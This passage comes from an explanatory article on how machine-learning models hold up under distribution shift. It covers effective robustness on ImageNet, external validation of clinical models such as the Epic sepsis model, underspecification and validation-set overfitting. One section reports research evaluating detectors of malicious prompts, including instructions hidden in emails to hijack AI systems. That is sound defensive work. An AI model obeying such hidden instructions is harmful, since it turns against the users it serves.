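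Their correction also lowers the slope of the line, from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01 ± 0.09. The ImageNet results therefore no longer show that better models lose less accuracy, but they still show a close relation between old and new scores.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses a model's own class probabilities to score how confusing a picture is. The new datasets in that study contained more confusing pictures than the original test set, which was a major source of the drop in accuracy.

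Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyse the same dependence in 25 tests of language models, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine. A score is an average over questions, so the most common difficulty level in a test gets the most weight. They estimated each question's difficulty from many models' answers, allowing for how capable each model was. In 10 of the 25 tests, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. An even spread is only a default for when nobody knows which mix of difficulties matters, so these tests are not necessarily wrong, but their results may not carry over to a use with a different mix.

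Suppose model A gets 98% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and model B gets 94% and 60%. On a test with 90% easy questions, A scores 92.2% and B 90.6%. On a test with equal numbers of each, A scores 69% and B 77%. B now looks much more robust, although neither model's accuracy on either kind of question has changed. Sun and colleagues prove that the gap between two models' scores can change by at most the distance between the two tests' difficulty mixes, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap varies with difficulty.

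### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate a model's robustness from its general accuracy. They define effective robustness as:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is accuracy on the original data and acc₂ is accuracy on the new data. The function β gives the baseline, which is the accuracy on the new data predicted from each original score. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models trained on ImageNet's standard training set without any technique meant to make them robust. A model on the fitted line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model with a positive value does better on the new data than its original score predicts.

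For the three invented models below, the baseline is the ImageNet line from Recht and colleagues. Model X scores 80% on the original data, so the line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new data, which matches X's actual score. The line predicts 57.5% for model Y, but Y scores 61%.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Deviation | Baseline | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
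| X | 80.0% | 68.6% | 11.4 points | 68.6% | 0 |
| Y | 70.0% | 61.0% | 9.0 points | 57.5% | 3.5 points |
| Z | 60.0% | 50.4% | 9.6 points | 46.4% | 4.0 points |

Y has the smallest deviation, Z has the highest effective robustness, and X is the most accurate on the new data. A team with a tolerance of 10 points would accept Y and Z and reject X, even though X makes 76 fewer mistakes per 1,000 pictures than Y. Someone choosing among these three models today should choose X. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher deciding which training method to develop. If Y's advantage of 3.5 points carried over to a model with 80% original accuracy, that model would reach 72.1% on the new data.

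The difference between Y and Z comes from the slope of the line. If the slope were exactly 1, every ordinary model would lose the same number of points, and a model's effective robustness would be that number minus its own deviation. The two measures would then rank all models identically. Engstrom and colleagues estimate a slope of 1.01, which is close to this, and Y would rank above Z if measured against their line. On CIFAR-10, where the slope is 1.69, the measures can disagree much more.

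Effective robustness also depends on the shape of the baseline. The Fisher vector model's accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, while the straight-line baseline predicts 18.8%, so the model appears to have an effective robustness of 5.3 points. Much of that is probably an artefact of using a straight line through the percentages, which would predict negative accuracy for a model that starts below 18%. Recht and colleagues found that a line fits the accuracies of all their ImageNet models better on a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%, and Taori and colleagues use a similar scale for their baseline.

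A training method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse on the original data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data when a developer applies the method:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the model without the method and f′ is the model with it. If some method had turned X into Y, its effective robustness would be 3.5 points, but its relative robustness would be −7.6. Taori and colleagues found a real case when they tested classifiers on neighbouring frames of a video, counting the worst answer in each group of frames. On one of the two video sets, models trained to resist deliberately altered pictures had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they did better on the video frames than their original accuracy predicted, but ordinary models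 would have given more correct answers.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found that most methods meant to improve robustness did not improve it on natural pictures. Success on artificially blurred or noisy pictures at most weakly predicted success on pictures that differed naturally. Training on more varied data was the main exception, though the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the baseline, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. More data was not enough by itself, since one network trained on 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below the baseline. No model had both large effective robustness and large relative robustness.

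### Why original accuracy often predicts new accuracy

These results concern ImageNet and similar datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in a wider range of tasks, using more than 3,000 trained models. After transforming both accuracy scales, they fitted a line to the models' old and new scores. They report R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

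| Change in the data | R² |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to pictures from ImageNet in the same classes | 0.991 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife pictures to cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife pictures, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

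In the first few rows, the type of model made little difference. Neural networks and much older methods, such as comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours in the training set, lay on the same line. Training a model for longer or on more pictures from the original distribution moved it along the line but not off it. For a team facing changes like these, improving the validation score is a reliable way to improve accuracy on the new data, and most other interventions have not yet been shown to add anything.

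Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model with skill s has this accuracy:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a skill of 1.19 gives 80% accuracy and a skill of 0.74 gives 70%. On harder pictures, with μ = 0.5, the accuracies fall to 68.7% and 56.8%, close to the 68.6% and 57.5% on the fitted ImageNet line. A uniform rise in difficulty alone can therefore lower every score, the weaker model's by more points, while preserving the ranking. Recht and colleagues warn that this is an illustration and not the true explanation.

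Miller and colleagues derive a line in another way, for two classes of cases that form two round clouds of points. They let the new data bring the clouds closer together, spread them out and push them in a random direction. With very many measurements per case, any classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds then has approximately this accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_orig)

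Here α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, γ is the factor by which their spread changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If α/γ is 0.7, an original accuracy of 90% becomes 81.5%, 80% becomes 72.2%, and 50% stays at 50%. The coin-tossing classifier, which has a perfect deviation of zero, would therefore also have an effective robustness of zero, meaning that by this measure it is no more robust than any other ordinary model.

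The derivation requires the direction of the push to be unrelated to the classifier and the spread of the data to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added plain random noise to the pictures, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Medical images are the most worrying exception. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and training on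 heavily altered copies of the images only reduced it. Ordinary models with the same original score therefore vary too much at the new hospital to provide much of a baseline.

A model that relies on a shortcut, like the yellow tint of the first mole clinic's lamps, can even have a higher validation score than another model and do worse on new data. In a simple case constructed in *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), a model that uses the shortcut is 85.8% accurate on the original distribution and 25.0% on the new one, while a model that uses a feature with the same meaning in both places is 67.1% accurate on the original and 68.0% on the new.

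*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds a reversed trend across collections of models. In one experiment, colour partly predicted the labels of handwritten digits in the training data, and some of those labels were wrong. The test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. Models with higher original accuracy also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels, so the colour shortcut alone did not cause it.

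Reversals like this are rare in published comparisons. Ordinary training, with no attempt to avoid shortcuts, often gives the best accuracy on new data. This may be because shortcuts do little harm in practice, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks cannot reveal the harm.

The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows and camels. If the training pictures usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. Pictures of camels on grass will expose this, but new pictures of cows on grass will not, even if they come from another country and another camera. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives one condition for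 a suitable benchmark: the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data, or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Under the conditions that Salaudeen and colleagues derive, a strong positive line should not appear. Most leading benchmarks show one, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified as tests of reliance on shortcuts. Recht and colleagues were trying to reproduce the original distributions, so it is not a flaw that their test sets left most shortcuts intact. But even a line with an R² of 0.99 is little help in predicting how models will do in a setting where a shortcut breaks, and a team cannot tell from the line whether a shortcut will break in its next setting.

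Even when models with higher validation accuracy also have higher overall accuracy on a new test set, they can do worse on part of it. Suppose two mole classifiers have validation accuracies of 80% and 90%, and a new clinic tests both on 1,000 photographs. On 600 photographs taken under unfamiliar lamps, the first gets 70% right and the second 66%. On the other 400, the first gets 60% right and the second 75%. The second classifier is more accurate overall, by 69.6% to 66%, although it is less accurate on the group that makes up more than half of the photographs.

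Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They found groups of pictures, sometimes more than half of the new test set, on which higher original accuracy went with lower new accuracy. A search for negative trends will find some by chance in any large dataset, but chance is a less likely explanation here, given the size of these groups and the recognisable features their pictures share. The average over the whole test set may still be the right measure for someone who will meet the same mixture of pictures, but it would mislead a clinic whose patients mostly resemble one of these groups.

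### Which models set the baseline

Even where a clear line exists, a model's effective robustness depends on which models are used to define the line. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that for other changes in the data, the baseline may depend on a model's architecture as well as its original accuracy. Miller and colleagues show that it can also depend on the training data. On the wildlife pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. Suppose that, at an original accuracy of 70%, networks trained from scratch typically reach 50% with new cameras and pretrained ones typically reach 56%. A pretrained network with 70% accuracy on the original data and 56% with new cameras then has an effective robustness of 6 points against the first group and zero against the second.

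Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite pictures stay on the same line as networks trained from scratch. But when Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, the networks left the line and lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set. A model trained on CIFAR-10 has probably picked up patterns that work especially well on the original test pictures. The ImageNet networks don't have that advantage to lose, so their smaller loss may come partly from a lower original score, and not from any special ability with new pictures.

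A classifier can also have high effective robustness because its training data resembled the new data. If the mole clinic's team trained a classifier on photographs from the second town, it might do poorly at the first clinic and well in the second town. Its effective robustness would be high compared with classifiers trained at the first clinic, but that would be no reason to expect good results at a third clinic. Gains from more varied training data may have the same limitation. Miller and colleagues note that extra data may contain information about the change that the test is meant to measure, which would lift a model above the line without making it more robust to other changes.

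Building a baseline also requires many models. Taori and colleagues had 78 public ImageNet networks to draw on, but few specialised tasks have a comparable collection. The managers in the second town know that their classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 84.3%. To find out whether that is better or worse than expected, they would need a few dozen other mole classifiers, each tested at both clinics.

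## Robustness as something to be measured afresh in each setting

To decide whether to keep their classifier, the managers in the second town mainly need to know how often it is right about their own patients, which they can estimate from their 2,000 labelled photographs. They don't need to know how a few dozen other classifiers would have done there. Some medical statisticians conclude from cases like this that a test validates a model only for one population, place and time.

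In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for measuring robustness afresh in each setting. They want more external validation, but they object to treating one good result at one hospital as proof that the model works elsewhere. Calling a model "validated" encourages that mistake, and Collins and colleagues warn that readers may even take the word as approval for use in clinics.

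### Patients, measurements and time

Much of the evidence uses the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic when outcomes are yes-or-no. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A model with an AUC of 0.76 ranks about 76 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

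Patients differ between hospitals, even when the hospitals use the same rules for whom to include. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had malignant tumours, compared with 10% at other centres, and every model had a higher AUC at the specialist centres. A model that predicted deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87, so a hospital that knew only the average could not tell how well the model would perform on its own patients.

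Measurements differ too. One network for finding hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently learned a good deal about how the hospitals handled suspected fractures and very little about fractures themselves. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model fitted to rough measurements can also do worse when a hospital measures the same things more carefully.

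A model can go out of date even at the same hospitals. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, but its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes, became much worse. A team that measured only AUC would have called EuroSCORE stable, even though surgeons who quoted its risks would have misled their patients.

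Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the death that the model predicted doesn't happen.

Van Calster and colleagues hold that even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee a good result in the next one. This is true, but no test can guarantee future results, including a local one. A clinic that tests a classifier in March and uses it in April assumes that April's patients will resemble March's. Anyone who trusts a local test accepts that results carry over to some extent, so the dispute is about how far. The practical advice of Van Calster and colleagues still holds. They want developers to test in many places and report how much the results vary, and hospitals to run a local test before using a model and keep monitoring it afterwards. They also question some journals' rule that papers on new models must include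 an external validation, because it may tempt researchers to report the one setting where the model did well.

### Models with the same score that behave differently

Another reason to test again, besides changes in patients and equipment, is that a validation score may not determine how a model behaves in a new setting, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the original distribution.

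They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They then tested all 50 on the ImageNet validation pictures, on altered versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

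| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the original pictures. On pixelated pictures, about 95% of them fall between 15% and 24% if the scores follow a bell curve. The validation score was little help in picking the copies that did better on pixelated pictures. This is compatible with the straight lines in the previous section, because those lines relate models whose original accuracies differ widely. The large spread on pixelated pictures comes from an artificial change, and the copies varied much less on ObjectNet's natural photographs.

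D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect with a more realistic change. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the copies' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but this difference did not easily explain the extra variation.

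Underspecification differs from reliance on a shortcut that improves scores on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles. The marks helped to predict the labels, so any network trained to score as well as possible on those data would have relied on them too. With underspecification, one trained copy of a network may work with the new camera while another does not. A team could then test several copies on images from that camera and keep the best, though it would need further images to score the chosen copy. A team that retrains a model with the same data and settings also cannot assume that an earlier local result still applies.

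### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

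The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

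The change of hospital is only one possible cause of the lower AUC, because the researchers also changed what counted as a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. His objection matters for a hospital that wants early warnings, because an alert about a patient whose doctor has already ordered antibiotics comes too late to help. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)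 describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received any treatment or tests for sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

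In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

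| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Share of all patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The first version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems, so the new one is an improvement. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and this time the developer's figures roughly matched what hospitals found. But those figures couldn't be used to decide where to set the alert. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. And since every system had tuned the model, the results don't show how well it works in a new setting without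 tuning.

The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available, because the second version's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Even a single hospital group can contain several settings. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it there without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not affect the results. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under one of these definitions, the AUC for predictions eight hours ahead was 0.90 in emergency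 departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### A deviation without any change in the error rates

In the four-system test, MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, partly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, depends on how common positive cases are as well as on the model.

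Suppose a mole classifier flags 80% of dangerous moles (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Two clinics each use it on 2,000 photographs. One in five moles is dangerous at the first clinic, and one in twenty at the second.

| | One in five dangerous | One in twenty dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous moles | 400 | 100 |
| Dangerous moles flagged | 320 | 80 |
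| Harmless moles | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 80% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94% |

With π for the share of cases that are positive, the general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The classifier has the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both clinics, yet its precision falls by 34 points while its accuracy rises by 2. Reporting only precision would make the model look like it was failing in the second clinic, while reporting only accuracy would make it look unusually robust. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend directly on how common the condition is.

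This example only partly supports local measurement. If the second clinic knows that one in twenty of its moles is dangerous, it can calculate the new precision from the formula without testing the classifier. But the calculation works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. Where fewer patients are ill, their disease may also be milder or at an earlier stage, which makes it harder to spot.

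### Holding out whole data sets

Before releasing a model, developers can imitate a change of setting by training it on data from all their sources except one and testing it on the one left out. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this for medical studies. Fomin (2026) applied it in *When Benchmarks Lie* to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI system that reads it.

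Fomin combined 18 public data sets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers it computes while processing each prompt. The AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, where every data set contributed prompts to both training and testing, and 0.997 on official test sets from six of the same sources. When he held out each data set in turn, the AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. Given one harmless and one malicious prompt, the classifier ranked the harmless one as more likely to be malicious in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in about 88 of every 1,000 when the prompts came from data sets left out of training.

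The test prompts were new to the classifier but came from familiar sources, so accuracy on them did not reveal the loss. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models and found gaps between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The effect varied widely between data sets. When Fomin held a whole data set out of training, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the official test set to 96.7% for one data set, and from 94.5% to 69.1% for another.

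The gap may arise partly because a classifier can recognise where a prompt comes from. Eleven of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. But large gaps also appeared in data sets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 of a point. Fomin therefore does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for improving performance on new sources failed to close the gap.

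The pooled figure of 0.912 does not predict how well a classifier will perform at any particular company. In one data set of attacks on AI systems that use software tools, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks without having trained on that data set. A classifier built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them, although its cross-validation AUC was 0.998. Public data sets may also be quite unlike the prompts a company receives, and attackers can change their methods to avoid detection.

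### Comparing like with like

A model may score lower at a new hospital because outcomes for patients there are harder to predict than for those the developers had, rather than because the model is faulty. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate these explanations using records of patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter.

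The records covered 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. The researchers held out one hospital at a time and trained a model to predict death within 30 days, using most of the patients from the other four hospitals and keeping the rest for an internal test. They measured errors with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

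To match the patients, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and then reconstructs it, on data from the four development hospitals. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a patient as unlike those in the development data. The researchers then gave each patient at the fifth hospital this weight:

weight = similarity to the development data / similarity to the new hospital's data

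The weighting therefore gave more influence to patients typical of the development hospitals and less to those specific to the new hospital. Before weighting, four of the five hospitals showed a gap between the internal and external scores. After weighting, the gap shrank or vanished at three of them (hospitals 1, 3 and 4), but a more pronounced gap remained at hospital 5.

Matching patients on recorded characteristics cannot correct for differences that the records do not contain, which may explain the result at Hospital 5. After weighting, its death rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the development hospitals, so patients with similar records still had different chances of dying.

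Van Calster and colleagues cite an older result that is similar but less favourable to the models. Across 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so those differences explained only a third of the loss.

The Dutch results also rest on few deaths. The published death rates imply between about 45 and 81 deaths at each hospital, so when the researchers divided a hospital's patients into ten groups by similarity, each group contained fewer than ten deaths on average. The Brier score also depends on the death rate itself. A model that gave every patient the hospital's exact death rate would score 0.037 at hospital 4, where 3.9% died, and 0.026 at hospital 5, where 2.7% died, although it would be equally uninformative at both. This effect may explain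 some of the gaps between hospitals.

### The hospital that must treat the patients it has

Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not offer matching as a substitute for a local result. The matched score is useful to the development hospitals for judging whether their model is sound for their own patients, but a new hospital needs the ordinary unweighted score first, because it has to treat the unusual patients too. At all five hospitals, the model's errors were markedly larger for patients unlike those in the development data, and such patients made up a substantial share at hospitals 1, 4 and 5. Matching removed much or all of the apparent failure at hospitals 1 and 4, but a large group of patients there still got worse predictions.

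The second mole clinic could be in the same position. Suppose 70% of its patients resemble the first clinic's, and the classifier is correct for 89% of them but for only 73.3% of the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is then 84.3%, as the managers measured. Matching would give a score of about 89% and indicate that the classifier has no general fault, but the clinic would still get just as many wrong answers.

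The matched score does help the managers choose a remedy. For every 1,000 patients, they could send the unusual 300 photographs to a specialist and use the classifier for the other 700, where it would make 77 mistakes. If the classifier had done equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar patients, sorting them this way would not have lowered its error rate.

A more practical objection is that many hospitals have too few cases to measure robustness well. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths in eleven years of records. At that rate it would need more than twenty years to reach 100, and by then its patients and treatments would have changed.

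The objection is much weaker where the outcome is common and the hospital already records it. Michigan had 2,552 cases of sepsis in ten months, and the researchers could identify them from existing records. A mole clinic has higher costs because it has to pay specialists to label every photograph.

Even a small test can reveal a very large shortfall in performance. Suppose a developer promises that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, and a clinic has only 50 dangerous moles to test it on. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points. If the classifier finds 20 of the 50, or 40%, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the clinic should not use the classifier. If it finds 37, or 74%, the clinic can't tell whether the promise was false. The clinic then has to rely partly on evidence from other places, and the range of results across many clinics is more useful for this than one clinic's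 good score.

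## Whether repeated use of the validation set explains the drop

The classifier's 5.7-point drop in the second town could come mainly from the choice of version (an adaptivity gap) or mainly from the change of clinic (a distribution gap). In the first case, a fresh sample from the first clinic would also show the drop, and using the validation set more carefully would reduce it. In the second case, that sample would not show the drop, and more care with the validation set would not help patients in the second town.

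### How lucky the best of many models is

Suppose a team trains 100 mole classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, whose mistakes are independent of each other. On 2,000 validation photographs, the standard error of each score is 0.67 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will be about 91.7%. The classifier that got it will still be right 90% of the time on new photographs from the same clinic, like the other 99, so its validation score is about 1.7 points too high.

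The inflation grows slowly with the number of models, from about 1 point for the best of ten to about 2 points for the best of 1,000. The size of the validation set matters more. With only 200 photographs, the best of 100 models would score about 5 points too high.

Real candidates differ in quality, so luck adds less to the winner's score. If the 100 true accuracies vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner is probably one of the better models, and luck adds only about 0.5 points.

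Choosing the best model also inflates its validation score less when the models make the same mistakes. If two such classifiers make mistakes independently, one is right and the other wrong on 18% of photographs. If they share enough mistakes to reduce this to 4.5%, the chance differences between their scores are half as large, and the best score among 100 models is only about 0.8 points too high. An unusually easy set of validation photographs would still raise every score, but choosing between the models doesn't add to this ordinary sampling error.

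*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes earlier work that applies this reasoning to real models. In 2019, Horia Mania and co-authors argued that the models people submit in practice often make very similar predictions, and proved tighter limits on the inflation for such models. That same year, Vitaly Feldman and co-authors showed that having many classes can also reduce the inflation.

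If all the candidates are equally good, the only harm in picking the luckiest is that it raises expectations. But a lucky model can also outscore a better one. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and co-authors of automatic searches for good training settings. Overfitting to the validation score was common in these searches and usually mild, but it sometimes led to settings that did worse on new data than simple defaults.

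### Adaptive reuse and the Ladder

Teams usually score one model and use the result to design the next, rather than training all their candidates before looking at any score. This adaptive reuse of the validation set can inflate validation accuracy much more than picking the best model from a fixed list.

If a team submits 100 lists of random "refer" or "leave" answers for the 2,000 validation photographs, the best list will get about 52.8% right. The team can do better by reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer across all 100 lists for each photograph. The combined answers will score about 57%, or about 64% with 400 lists. On new photographs, the same procedure will be right only half the time.

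Cynthia Dwork and co-authors worked out in 2015 how to limit such damage. They count how many different final models the answers from the validation set could lead to. In the form that Bertran and colleagues use, the limit on the error of the validation score is:

|A_S − A_D| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

As before, A_S is the accuracy on the validation set and A_D the accuracy on its distribution. M is the number of possible final models, n is the number of cases, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. For the mole clinic, with 2,000 cases and δ at 5%, the formula gives these limits:

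| How the team arrives at its model | Possible final models | Largest error of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It trains one version | 1 | 3.0 points |
| It trains 40 versions before seeing any score | 40 | 4.3 points |
| It trains 40 in turn and learns only whether each beats the best so far, with at most seven improvements | 3.9 million | 6.9 points |
| It trains 40 in turn and sees every exact score | 2,001 to the power of 40 | 28 points |

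These figures are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. If the clinic's 40 versions were equally good and independent, the winner's validation score would typically overstate its accuracy by about 1.4 points. But the last row shows why theorists worried about leaderboards, where a team can react to exact scores and this way of counting no longer guarantees much.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule to limit overfitting to competition leaderboards. The leaderboard updates a competitor's best score only when a new model beats it, and it publishes a rounded number. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With this version, the team with 100 random lists would get "improved" about five times. It couldn't tell which of the other lists had scored above 50%, so it couldn't carry out its vote.

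### What happened in competitions

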